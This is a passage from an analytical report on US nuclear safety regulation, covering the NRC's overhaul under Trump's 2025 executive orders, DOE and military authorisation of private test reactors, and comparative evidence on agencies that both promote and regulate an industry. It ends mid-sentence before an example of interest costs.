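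Trump's order required the NRC to work on its rules with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), and DOGE staff soon took part in the agency's work. E&E News reported in July 2025 that a DOGE representative had met the NRC's chairman and senior staff in May. According to three people who knew about the meeting, the representative said the agency would be expected to "rubber stamp" new reactors that the DOE or the military had already tested.

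Nobody has published a record of the meeting, and the three people were anonymous. The NRC's later rule on reusing DOE and military test data still requires the agency to review each application itself. FedScoop reported that Nieh, asked about the rule in May 2026, told senators there would be "no rubber-stamping". If the report of the meeting was accurate, the NRC resisted at least part of the demand.

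Seth Cohen, whose role is better documented, was a corporate lawyer who came to the NRC with DOGE, sat on the steering committee for the overhaul, and later became the DOE's chief counsel for nuclear policy. He left government in June 2026 and has since joined the board of Standard Nuclear, a fuel company, according to Freedom Bunker, which defends him. ProPublica named him as a central figure in reshaping regulation to benefit reactor firms backed by Silicon Valley. Cohen denied that motive. He said he had promised to resign before pushing for anything that could compromise public safety, and that he had given career staff the cover they needed to innovate.

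His sincerity is hard to judge from outside, but the arrangement would be a concern whoever held the job. Congress put the developers and the regulators in separate agencies in 1974, but Cohen helped direct the regulator's reform, then advised the department that develops reactors, and then joined a company in the industry. Japan's no-return rule was written to prevent part of this. Neither the 1974 Act nor the order has an equivalent rule.

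### The loss of experienced staff

The NRC's workforce shrank quickly over the same period. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published on 28 September 2026, found that the agency lost a net total of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Freedom Bunker, citing the full GAO document, reports a drop from 2,957 to 2,477, or 16 percent. About 740 people left, only four of whom were dismissed, and the NRC hired about 270.

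Part of the loss was ordinary turnover. At the fiscal 2024 attrition rate of 7.6 percent, about 450 people would have left in two years. About 290 more than that left, because attrition rose to 12.4 percent in fiscal 2025. The NRC also hired about 180 fewer people than it would have needed to replace the ordinary departures. Trump's federal hiring freeze explains much of this shortfall.

It is less clear how many of the extra departures he caused. The order called for staff cuts, which may have encouraged people to leave. But when the agency was still trying to grow, FEDweek reported that the NRC's inspector general had found a third of its staff eligible to retire, twice the government average. Reactor startups were also recruiting. Half of the outside organisations and experts that the GAO interviewed had hired former NRC employees, and Nieh said companies paid them far more than the government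 could.

Crowell told senators that the NRC had lost 510 people in 16 months and added 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). His main worry was the loss of "the very senior, most experienced folks", and he said that interns and fellows would replace them, FedScoop reported. The GAO's finding that most of the losses were retirements supports his account, and reviewers need experience most when a design is new.

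The NRC's leaders think the agency needs fewer people. Officials told the GAO that more efficient methods could eliminate the need for about 300 positions. By spring 2026 the NRC was again hiring more people than it lost. A large staff does not guarantee good or timely reviews. According to Government Executive (2017), the workforce grew from 3,100 in 2005 to nearly 4,000 in 2011 to prepare for applications that mostly never came. For fiscal 2027 the administration has requested money for 2,606 full-time positions. This would cut the number of budgeted positions, but it is slightly more than the number of people the NRC employed in June 2026, so the agency could still hire some.

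The NRC has made little use of the powers Congress gave it to compete for staff. The ADVANCE Act let it hire people directly, raise pay for scarce skills and award bonuses. By July 2026 it had given 18 people performance bonuses totaling $335,000 and had not used the other two powers. Officials said they first needed to finish a planning tool that would show which skills the agency had and lacked. They have postponed the tool several times, most recently to the last quarter of 2026. The GAO also found that the NRC had no way to measure whether the new powers would help.

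Until that tool is ready, the NRC cannot show that the remaining staff have the right skills for the coming applications. The people who told the GAO that they were not worried know the agency well, but many of them also gain from quick licences or from hiring the people who leave. The NRC has been slow to act on outside advice. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reported that the NRC had carried out none of the nine recommendations GAO had marked as priorities in May 2025. Licensing advanced reactors was one of the areas it highlighted.

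### Control of policy and interference in a licence

Nieh defended the NRC's position most directly when he spoke in June 2026. "Independence does not mean isolation," he said, adding that the agency was not isolating itself from the country's needs. Acharya (2026) reports that he described the NRC as aligned with the administration on faster licensing but insisted that its safety mission was not being compromised.

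The phrase closely follows the NRC's 1991 principles of good regulation, which state that "independence does not imply isolation". But the next sentence in the principles is about seeking facts and opinions openly from licensees and the public. They also require the agency to consider conflicting public interests, which gives Nieh some support, but they call for final decisions based on objective, unbiased assessments of the information. Alignment with a president's timetable is a different idea, though it need not conflict with the 1991 principles as long as a reviewer can still say no.

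Presidents have always influenced nuclear policy through appointments and budgets, and few people object to a president who wants more reactors. Telling the NRC to approve a particular plant would be much more serious, because the applicant and its opponents are entitled to a decision based on the evidence in their case, and the NRC must apply the adequate-protection test to that plant whatever the president's energy policy.

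There is strong evidence that the president controls the NRC's policy. Trump's order set the deadlines and prejudged the radiation question, the White House reviews the resulting rules, and Trump replaced the chairman and dismissed a commissioner. No public document shows the White House or DOGE ordering the NRC to grant or refuse a particular licence. The alleged "rubber stamp" remark comes closest, but it concerned a whole class of reactors and the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources.

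That absence is only modestly reassuring. Commissioners who can lose their jobs at any time may not need to be instructed, and an improper telephone call would leave few traces. The staff objections that Murray and Kaptur requested would be better evidence. A president who wants a particular reactor built quickly may also have little reason to pressure the NRC, because the DOE or the military can authorise some reactors without it.

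## Reactors authorised outside the regulator for strategic reasons

The American government has never needed an outside licence to run its nuclear weapons plants. The AEC owned them, hired contractors to operate them and judged for itself whether they were safe, and ERDA and then the DOE inherited the arrangement. Two of President Trump's orders of May 2025 extend similar powers to cover reactors that private companies design and pay for. The DOE has overseen few such reactors, but it has a long record with its own plants.

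### Hanford and Rocky Flats

The Hanford site in Washington State began making plutonium for bombs in 1944. Workers dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, and radioactive gas escaped up the chimneys. Researchers who reconstructed the releases for the government in the 1990s estimated that more than 700,000 curies of iodine-131 had escaped by 1951, most of it before 1948. That is more than 40,000 times the amount released at Three Mile Island. In December 1949 operators processed fuel that had barely cooled, in a secret experiment that released roughly 8,000 curies. People living downwind learned of it only in 1986, when the DOE released thousands of pages of records under public pressure.

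The early releases came in a wartime rush, and a large federally funded study found in 2002 that people with higher estimated doses did not have more thyroid disease. The secrecy is harder to excuse, because for decades residents who did not know about the iodine could not question the AEC's decisions or keep their children off contaminated milk.

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver shaped plutonium into bomb cores. After a fire there in 1969, a group of Colorado scientists tested the soil and found plutonium beyond the plant's boundary. The AEC confirmed this and traced most of it to leaking drums of waste oil. In June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant. Its contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine. The DOE was both Rockwell's customer and its safety overseer, and other agencies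 had to bring the case.

### A safety board that can only advise

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Department of Energy asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine its weapons reactors. The academy's panel reported in 1987 that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to find safety problems, and it recommended independent oversight. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms.

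The board can inspect the weapons plants, hold hearings and demand documents, but it cannot license a plant, fine a contractor or order a shutdown. It makes recommendations to the energy secretary, who must answer publicly but may refuse them. If it sees an imminent or severe threat, it can also take its recommendation to the president. Congress left the final decision with the Energy Department, which was also responsible for producing the weapons.

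Energy secretaries have accepted most of the board's recommendations, but the board depends on the DOE's goodwill. In 2018 the DOE issued an order restricting the board's access to some information and facilities, and Congress had to reaffirm that access the following year. The board also depends on the president to fill its seats, and early in 2025 it fell to two members, one short of a quorum. In 2026 it can still only advise, and only on defence facilities, so it does not oversee the private test reactors that the DOE has begun to authorise.

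### The legal basis for bypassing the NRC

The Atomic Energy Act lets two departments approve reactors without an NRC licence. Section 110 exempts facilities that a contractor builds or runs "under contract with and for the account of" the DOE. Section 91(b) lets the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, authorise reactors for military use, as Perkins Coie's *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs* explains. A company that wants to sell electricity to civilian customers still needs an NRC licence, according to Orrick's *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026).

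The 1974 Act also required an NRC licence for certain DOE reactors, including those the department runs "for the purpose of demonstrating the suitability for commercial application" of the design. Private companies want to test reactors mainly so that they can sell them, so every such test might seem to need an NRC licence.

In Executive Order 14301, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), Trump formally found that hardly any advanced reactors have been built in America, so testing one now is meant to establish whether the technology works at all. On that view the tests are research, and the DOE has jurisdiction as long as it has "sufficient control" over the reactor and the reactor does not produce commercial electricity.

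The finding is plausible for a reactor that has never run, but less convincing for a company that already has customers and is building a factory. The phrase "for the account of" also fits awkwardly, since the companies in the DOE's programme agreed to pay for everything themselves. But the government gets a contract, some control and the results of the research, and a court might think that enough.

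### How the DOE authorises a test reactor

Freedom Bunker (2026) lists five steps in the DOE's process for private developers:

1. A partnership agreement puts the project under the department's authority.
2. In a nuclear safety design agreement, the company and the DOE settle which safety standards the design has to meet.
3. A preliminary documented safety analysis sets out the hazards and the planned protections while the design is still developing.
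4. A final documented safety analysis covers the reactor as the company will operate it.
5. In a readiness review, the DOE checks that the equipment, staff and procedures are ready before startup.

This resembles the NRC's sequence of reviews, and a careful department could do it well. The main difference is that the DOE's process doesn't require the public hearing that an NRC application goes through, or the ACRS review that the NRC adds for new designs.

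Under Trump's order, the energy secretary also forms a team for each test reactor, made up of officials who can approve or oppose the application. The team "shall provide assistance to the applicant" to speed up the application, and every member reports directly to the secretary. The AEC's Division of Civilian Application had a similar double role in 1955. An official on a DOE team who finds a serious fault has to raise it as a member of a group assigned to help the company succeed.

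### AI data centres as a reason for speed

The companion order, Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), gives a more openly strategic reason. Trump began by writing that AI computing infrastructure at military bases and national laboratories needs dense, reliable power that external threats or grid failures cannot interrupt. He called the risk of losing that power strategic, and added that adversaries were rapidly exporting and deploying advanced reactors.

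The order directs the energy secretary to begin designating AI data centres as "critical defense facilities" if they are at DOE sites or operate in coordination with them. It also directs him to use all available legal authority to approve privately funded reactors on DOE land to power AI infrastructure and meet other national security needs. The goal is to have the first one running within 30 months, by late November 2027. Private projects that the DOE regulates for this purpose can draw on a bank of at least 20 tonnes of high-assay low-enriched uranium, a scarce, more concentrated fuel that many advanced designs need. A company that chooses the DOE as its regulator can therefore get fuel as well as save time.

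Data centres need a great deal of electricity, mostly for commercial AI, although some of the computing at the national laboratories supports weapons work. Standing on federal land does not obviously make a data centre a defence facility. The order bases these designations on a law about the security of the electric grid, so a designation does not by itself exempt a reactor from the NRC. It does give the DOE a national security argument for approving the reactor in place of the NRC. Outsiders would find that argument hard to test, because what a laboratory computes may be secret.

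Unlike a brief experiment, these reactors would also run for years and supply private users, so the DOE would be deciding on something close to a commercial power plant. Executive Order 14301 justifies its test reactors because they do not sell power commercially, and that reasoning would not easily cover a reactor that sells power to an AI company.

Executive Order 14299 requires the Army to start up a reactor that it regulates itself, on a base in the United States, by 30 September 2028. The Army will judge the safety of a reactor whose electricity it buys. In August 2026 the Army's Janus programme awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and run very small reactors at Army installations, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

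### The July 2026 target

Executive Order 14301 directed the energy secretary to create a pilot programme outside the national laboratories and to approve at least three reactors under it. The goal was for all three to reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026, the 250th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence. The order therefore set a minimum number of approvals before any company had applied, though the secretary could choose which reactors to approve. In August 2025 the DOE picked 11 projects from 10 companies.

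Four private reactors met the date, and a fifth followed a month later:

| Reactor | Company and place | Critical in 2026 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear, Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June | Zero power |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics, Utah | 18 June | Tens of kilowatts of heat |
| Unity | Deployable Energy, Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June | Physics test |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics, Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July | Zero power |
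| Groves-1 | Oklo, Lockhart, Texas | 5 August | Physics test |

The Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had exceeded the president's goal. Whether it met the exact terms of the order is less clear, because the pilot programme was meant for sites outside the national laboratories and three of the first four reactors were at the laboratory in Idaho. Deployable Energy also entered through a successor programme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, which had selected it only in April. Building four new reactors within a year was still a considerable achievement, and many in the industry had thought the goal unrealistic.

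Two other small designs went critical at a government test centre in Nevada: a Los Alamos experiment called ZiaCore in the spring and a one-fifth-scale version of Westinghouse's eVinci in August. Including these two, Freedom Bunker counted seven for the year by late November.

In a zero-power test, the chain reaction runs but produces almost no heat. The fuel stays cool and builds up very little radioactive material, so an accident could release little. Valar's reactor produced more heat, but a large power plant produces around three million kilowatts, about a hundred thousand times as much as Valar's. The tests can confirm that engineers predicted the chain reaction correctly, but not whether the cooling system copes at full power or how the fuel holds up after months of use. Those two questions caused most of the trouble in the AEC's time.

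More demanding tests are planned. In late October the DOE approved the final safety analysis for Radiant's 1-megawatt Kaleidos reactor, the first such analysis to cover full-power operation. Radiant was going through the readiness review in late November and plans to work up to the equivalent of 60 days at full power. Last Energy had approval for the safety analysis of a test in Texas with the full-size core of its 20-megawatt commercial design. Antares has dismantled Mark-0 to make room for a reactor that it wants to run at full electrical power for six months in 2027.

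### The DOE's rewritten standards

The companies could move so quickly partly because the DOE changed its rules. NPR reported in 2026 that the department had completely rewritten its safety and security standards to make approval easier. NPR's follow-up story, Boise State Public Radio's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026), reported that the department consulted the companies about the changes but not the public, and that it exempted the new reactors from environmental reviews. The DOE replied that the requirements it cut were "unnecessary" and that it had not compromised safety.

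The DOE may be right about many of the changes to its standards. It had written them over decades for a varied collection of plants, some full of weapons plutonium and old waste, and a tiny reactor that runs for a few weeks does not need all of them. But a regulator should be able to make that case in public, and the DOE applied the new standards before outsiders had a chance to test its reasoning. *NRC's "Nuclear Rubberstamp Commission" Rule*, by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, objects that the DOE also put its environmental exclusion for advanced reactors into immediate effect in February 2026 without asking for comments.

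Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told NPR that the changes were "taking us back to the 1950s". Engineers now know far more about reactors than the AEC did, and some of the new designs use fuel in small coated particles that resist melting, so the comparison is partly too harsh. But it fits in that the department that wants the reactors built is again setting the rules for them, with the applicants' help.

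### How the results return to the NRC

A test reactor earns no money, and its developer will eventually need an NRC licence. Section 5(d) of Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the DOE or the military had already tested, and to concentrate on new risks instead of "revisiting risks that have already been addressed". In October 2025 the NRC and the DOE signed an agreement on these terms. Camacho (2025) reported in *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing* that NRC reviews of such reactors would deal only with new risks or safety issues, such as later design changes. Some scientists and former regulators warned that this could endanger the public.

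The NRC turned the order into a formal rule in October 2026. A company with a new kind of reactor already had to prove that its safety features worked, either through a combination of analysis, tests and experience or by testing a prototype. The rule the NRC (2026) proposed in April would have added a third option, a DOE or military authorisation together with successful testing. The agency expected to avoid repeating technical reviews that those departments had already done, though it could not estimate how much this would save.

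The NRC received 136 comment submissions. Supporters, including Valar Atomics and the conservative think tank Heritage Foundation, called traditional licensing slow and expensive, FedScoop reported. Opponents, including New York's energy research authority and Oregon's energy department, argued that the DOE and the military tolerate different levels of risk and have different rules on containment, and that some of their data might be classified. Beyond Nuclear and 12 other groups filed joint comments against the rule. Beyond Nuclear (2026) argues that an executive order cannot excuse the NRC from the Atomic Energy Act and other statutes.

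The agency then made two useful changes to the text. It moved the new option from the list of ways to prove a design's safety to a separate provision, where the applicant must show how the earlier authorisation satisfies the existing requirement for proof. It also clarified that the applicant must still meet every other rule, and added examples of information that can support an application. In the NRC's final version, an applicant must explain any change in the design, the site, the hazards or the assumptions behind the earlier safety case. For a plant under Part 53, it must also show that the safety features work together over the plant's whole lifetime and the full range of conditions.

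On paper, the final rule only provides a way to present evidence, and the NRC must still review each design itself. But reviewers have to decide how closely to examine work that the DOE has already accepted.

A company might calculate how much radioactive material its fuel would release if it overheated, have the DOE accept the calculation for a test on a remote site, and then cite it in an application to put the same reactor at a hospital. NRC staff must ask whether the new site changes the result, because people now live close by. They may redo the calculation but don't have to. Nieh wants the NRC to review repeat designs in about 12 months, and accepting the DOE's result would save his depleted staff hours on a question that takes long to check. If they did, any error the DOE's team had missed would remain in a design meant for many sites.

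Guidance that the NRC signed in December 2025 lets its staff observe the Energy Department's and the Pentagon's reactor reviews, ask questions and submit comments, but not stop a test (Camacho, 2026, *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*). This may catch errors early, and it gives the staff a better idea of what they can trust. On 23 November 2026, two days before the rule took effect, the agency issued further guidance to help applicants match earlier authorisations to its own requirements (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

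Radiant's plans for its Kaleidos reactor show how closely the routes now connect. The DOE is overseeing a test of the reactor in Idaho, and in October the Army assessed a site at Fort Benning, Georgia, for three of them. The NRC is separately considering a licence for a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where Radiant would fuel the reactors. Radiant told NPR it aims to build around 50 a year. A test of one unit under DOE rules could therefore shape the evidence for a whole fleet.

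The NRC's rule is also in tension with the administration's legal argument that the DOE can authorise these tests without the NRC because their purpose is not to demonstrate that a design suits commercial use. In the rule, the NRC calls the same machines "demonstration reactors" and lets companies use the results to support a commercial licence. It is reasonable to argue that companies should be able to use the data, since research often turns out to be commercially useful and ignoring good data because of its source would be wasteful. But that argument does not justify exempting a reactor from Congress's rule for demonstration reactors when the company planned the commercial use from the start.

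### The case for small, quick tests

The strongest argument for the pilot programme is that building something is the best way to find out what is wrong with it. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*, which supports the programme, argues that nuclear developers have often gone straight from designs to full-size commercial plants, so unsolved problems appeared when they were most expensive to fix. Its example is the two large reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, where builders repeatedly ran into trouble. Small reactors are cheap enough to test first. The article concedes that choosing the Fourth of July was partly for show and that the tests did not produce a commercial reactor.

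Safety regulators have also wanted evidence from tests, as the ACRS did before the AEC let the Fermi reactor go ahead. If the DOE's tests produce reliable data on designs that have never operated, the NRC will depend less on applicants' predictions. A zero-power test mainly puts the site's staff at risk, so it makes sense to require less paperwork for one than for a plant near a city.

SL-1 was a small prototype reactor that the Army wanted for remote bases. It was part of a programme that the military needed for strategic reasons, and it operated outside the commercial licensing system. On 3 January 1961, three operators died at the AEC's testing station in Idaho when one of them pulled a control rod too far out. The power surged within a fraction of a second and the water in the vessel slammed upwards. The design had a basic weakness, because moving a single rod was enough to start the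 reactor. The remote site protected the public.

Lyman's main objection to the current programme concerns what comes after the tests. He accepts that the reactors may work but says this is different from running a power plant that makes electricity safely and steadily. He worries that looser standards for security and environmental monitoring will spread as factories produce small reactors for sites across the country. The DOE's light rules for an experiment in the Utah desert would then become the starting point for reactors in ordinary towns.

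That risk depends on how the NRC uses its new rule. A test is most useful for checking the applicant's calculations against measurements, especially at full power. NRC staff could insist on seeing the raw data and repeating the most important analyses. If they do, a fast test leads to a better review. If they treat the DOE's approval itself as the evidence, the NRC will be relying on a department that had orders to approve at least three reactors and whose officials were told to help the applicants.

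## Does a double mandate make regulation less safe? The comparative evidence

The AEC and NISA are weak evidence for the general rule usually drawn from them, that a body that promotes a technology should not also judge its safety. People study these two agencies because they failed. A regulator with a double mandate and no major accident gets no official inquiry, so nobody knows how many such regulators there are. Investigators who arrive after an accident also know the outcome, and they can always find a conflict between an agency's two jobs.

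Nuclear accidents are also too rare for accident counts to show whether separation makes regulation safer. Suppose separation cut the yearly chance of a serious accident from one in 2,000 per reactor to one in 4,000. A country with 50 reactors would then expect an accident every 80 years instead of every 40, and it could take centuries to notice the difference. Researchers have therefore had to study agencies' routine work or look at other industries.

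### Ratings of 144 agencies

The most systematic test is Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2012), a Harvard dissertation that he later turned into a book. He suspected that dramatic failures such as Fukushima had made agencies with several missions look worse than they usually are. He used the scores that the White House budget office, working with the agencies, gave nearly every federal programme from 2002 to 2008. He took the part of each score that measured whether a programme had met its goals and calculated an average out of 100 for each of 144 agencies, weighting programmes by their funding. He counted an agency as a multi-purpose regulator if it had at least one regulatory programme and one of another kind.

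| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulates only | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Does both | 38 | 47.9 |

The agencies that did both scored nine points lower than all the others taken together. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear by chance less than 2 percent of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan controlled for each agency's funding and parent department. Single-purpose regulators score 32 percent higher than multi-purpose ones, which makes the multi-purpose ones 24 percent lower. A Cato Institute review of the book reverses the comparison and reports that multi-purpose regulators score 32 percent lower.

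Carrigan also found that, within the multi-purpose agencies, regulatory programmes scored about the same as other programmes (49.0 against 48.2), so these agencies did both jobs about equally badly. If promotion had crowded out regulation, the regulatory programmes should have scored worse. Confusion among staff seems to be part of the explanation. In surveys, 29 percent of employees at multi-purpose regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32 percent elsewhere.

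*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), a later study of federal agencies, is closer to the nuclear case. It found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people, as the AEC had to with the electric utilities. This is less of a problem for an agency that regulates one industry and gives grants to another, though Carrigan's first study grouped the two kinds of agency together.

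The ratings have serious limits as evidence about safety. They measure whether an agency met its stated goals, and a regulator could do well by issuing licences on time. The executive branch also graded its own programmes, and politics influenced the grades. Under President George W. Bush, an agency with a markedly more conservative reputation scored about 11 points higher, a larger effect than that of combining missions. Carrigan adjusted for this in some of his tests, but he could not rule out that Congress gives several missions to agencies whose work is difficult anyway. He argued that if poor performance leads politicians to split agencies up, some of the worst cases would drop out of the data, making the penalty for combining missions look smaller than it is.

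### Why agencies neglect safety

The legal scholar Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, uses an economic model to predict which goal will suffer. In the model, someone delegates several tasks and rewards the results. Biber predicts that an agency will tend to do well at tasks that help each other. When two tasks compete, it will put more effort into the one its overseers can measure. The theory does not depend on regulatory capture, because it predicts the same result even if the staff are honest, share Congress's aims and have no ties to the industry.

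Safety and promotion support each other over decades, because a bad accident can ruin an industry, but in any given month they often compete. A congressional committee can count the licences an agency has issued and the weeks each one took, but not the accidents that careful review prevented. Biber's theory therefore predicts that an agency that also promotes the industry will neglect safety at the margin, for example by skipping an extra test or not asking an awkward question, even if it sincerely wants safe reactors.

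This may also explain why Carrigan found no gap between regulatory and other programmes. His scores depend on goals that officials could assess, so they would not reflect neglect of the parts of safety that are hard to measure.

Separating promotion from regulation does not remove the problem Biber describes. A regulator with no duty to promote still has to be both quick and careful, and speed is easier to measure. When NRC staff let Davis-Besse keep running, they were following a performance goal of reducing unnecessary burden. The 18-month deadline in Executive Order 14300 gives the agency another measurable goal without making careful review easier to measure.

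Biber uses the AEC as an example of a split, but he thinks that splitting agencies will seldom solve the problem. Some tasks are too closely connected to separate. It would be "just plain silly", he writes, to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land. Congress can instead require an agency to collect better information about the goal it neglects, have a second agency comment on its decisions, or give the second agency power to block them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises the DOE but cannot overrule it, is close to the commenting model. Biber expects a veto to work better than comments but to cause more delay and litigation.

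### The offshore oil regulator

Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail?* (2017) weighs the possible benefits of combining missions against the costs. In 2010 Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve. Ben Bernanke, its chairman, and Paul Volcker, a former chairman, argued that supervising banks gave the Fed information it needed to manage the economy. Harold Price and William Mitchell had made a similar case in the 1950s for keeping the AEC whole. Congress left most bank supervision where it was but moved consumer protection to a new bureau.

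Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated safety. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and spilling several million barrels of oil. About a month later the Secretary of the Interior, Ken Salazar, ordered the agency split into three because its missions were "distinct and conflicting". Revenue collection moved to a separate office in October 2010, and separate bureaus for leasing and safety opened a year later.

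Carrigan found little support for the view, held by many critics, that collecting revenue had made the MMS reluctant to restrain drilling. The revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado and the offshore staff mainly in Louisiana, with different systems and skills. Before 2010, the revenue side attracted most of the criticism from Congress and auditors. If anything, the offshore staff hindered revenue collection by not passing on the production data that the revenue auditors needed.

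Leasing and safety were much more closely connected, and deliberately so. Before 1982 two agencies had shared the work and coordinated badly, and companies had been able to remove oil without reporting it. The founders of the MMS put leasing and safety together to fix that. Carrigan accepts that this made a conflict possible, but argues that politicians were the ones who tipped the balance toward drilling:

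- In 1995 Congress cut the payments due on oil from deep water to encourage drilling there. In 2006 it told the MMS to offer 8.3 million acres for lease within a year, most of which had been off limits.
- Offshore regulation was an important subject of 21 congressional hearings in the agency's first 13 years. In the next 15 it came up at length in only one.
- Funding for offshore safety regulation fell by 24 percent between 1983 and 1997. It then recovered, but more slowly than funding for leasing.

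The MMS could also cite a good record. Spills from offshore work in federal waters fell from almost 380,000 barrels in 1965–1970 to about 10,000 in 1992–1997, and the agency won awards for cooperating with industry. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama said that oil rigs "today generally don't cause spills". Carrigan thinks a separate safety regulator would have faced the same pressure and might have done much the same.

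Carrigan's evidence of political pressure is convincing, but it doesn't show that the agency's structure made no difference. In the MMS, demands for more leases went to the same managers who ran the inspections. The head of a separate safety bureau could at least have objected in public, and a new leasing law would not have been directed at that bureau. Carrigan concedes that separation could help if it insulated officials from political pressure.

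The Trump administration reversed half of the split on 10 July 2026, when Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the leasing and safety bureaus into one agency. Revenue collection stays separate, but Carrigan's evidence suggests that division mattered less. The order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, cites duplicated managers and computer systems, and says the merger will advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. The complaints about duplication are fair, but the order also has promotional and strategic aims. It says that reviews blamed the 2010 disaster mainly on failures by companies and not on the way the MMS was organised. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster did blame the companies, but it also faulted federal oversight and recommended an independent safety agency within the Department of the Interior.

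No spill on the scale of 2010 happened in American waters while the bureaus were separate. This is weak evidence for separation, because the country's worst offshore accident before 2010 was in 1969, and the combined MMS had itself gone 28 years without a disaster. The new agency keeps the safety rules written after the 2010 spill, and its director must set clear lines of authority for safety enforcement. Former investigators still warn that the merger could weaken oversight (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026), and leading Democrats have asked the GAO to look into the merger (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). Staffing may matter more than the merger. Both bureaus had already lost scores of employees before they were combined, and the administration has proposed cutting the new agency's funding (Northey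 and Stevenson, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, 2026).

### The Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines and aircraft makers and runs air traffic control. For decades it also had a legal duty to promote flying. In May 1996 a fire in the cargo hold brought down a ValuJet airliner in Florida, killing all 110 people aboard. Investigators found that the FAA had contributed to the accident by not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that kind of hold. Later that year Congress took promotion out of the FAA's main policy goals and made safety the highest priority.

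This changed the law's wording more than it separated the FAA's two roles. The negotiators who settled the final text said they were addressing public perceptions and did not expect the agency to reorganise. As Biber points out, the FAA still had a legal duty in 2000 to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics". The FAA case therefore shows what happens when lawmakers soften a double mandate on paper.

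In the 2010s Boeing put larger engines on its 737 to compete with a new Airbus model. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, and FAA safety engineers did not fully understand the change. The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf, and Congress had encouraged the agency to expand this arrangement. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017.

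A faulty sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, and the plane crashed into the sea. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in the same way, bringing the total deaths to 346. China, the European Union and many other governments grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did.

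A House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's urging. The missing information and the heavy delegation clearly show that the FAA depended on the company it regulated. The promotional duty may have mattered too, but the same thing could have happened at an agency that had never had one. The NRC, for example, relied on FirstEnergy's account of Davis-Besse.

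Under the FAA's oversight, American airlines also went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash. Much of this record is due to the airlines themselves and to the huge number of flights, which reveal problems quickly and let engineers fix them. Nuclear regulators get far less information of this kind, especially about new designs.

### Whether a separate regulator is too cautious

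A regulator with no stake in a technology's benefits may be too strict. People blame it for an accident but rarely for a plant that nobody built, and the harm from not having that plant is spread over many people who don't know the cause. Biber's theory supports this worry too, since the harm from excessive caution is also hard to measure. He notes that Congress tells the Food and Drug Administration both to keep unsafe drugs off the market and to review new ones promptly, because patients can suffer from delay as well as from bad drugs.

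The pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights complains that the NRC is not allowed to consider the risk of too little electricity or admit that blocking a reactor may mean burning more coal. This is partly right, since the agency's "adequate protection" standard covers only radiological hazards. But the agency does compare a proposed plant with other sources of power in its environmental reviews.

Critics usually point to how few reactors the country has built since 1975. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) repeats a figure from the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, that the NRC has approved only two plants under the licensing system it adopted in 1989. That figure can only be a count of finished reactors, because the NRC granted combined licences for 14 reactors between 2012 and 2018. Utilities completed two of them, at Vogtle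 in Georgia, abandoned two in South Carolina after spending billions of dollars, and never started the rest. The long reviews may have put off other applicants, but the NRC did not refuse these plants.

The earlier collapse in orders also began too soon for the NRC to have caused it. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, the year the agency opened. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 percent a year, but it grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis. Utilities that had planned for the old rate did not need the plants, and they eventually cancelled more than 100 reactor orders, including many for plants already under construction.

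Interest rates made the remaining projects far more expensive. A utility borrows for years before a plant earns anything, so a delay costs more when rates are high. In the following invented example, a company spends $1 billion in equal yearly amounts and pays interest until the plant opens:

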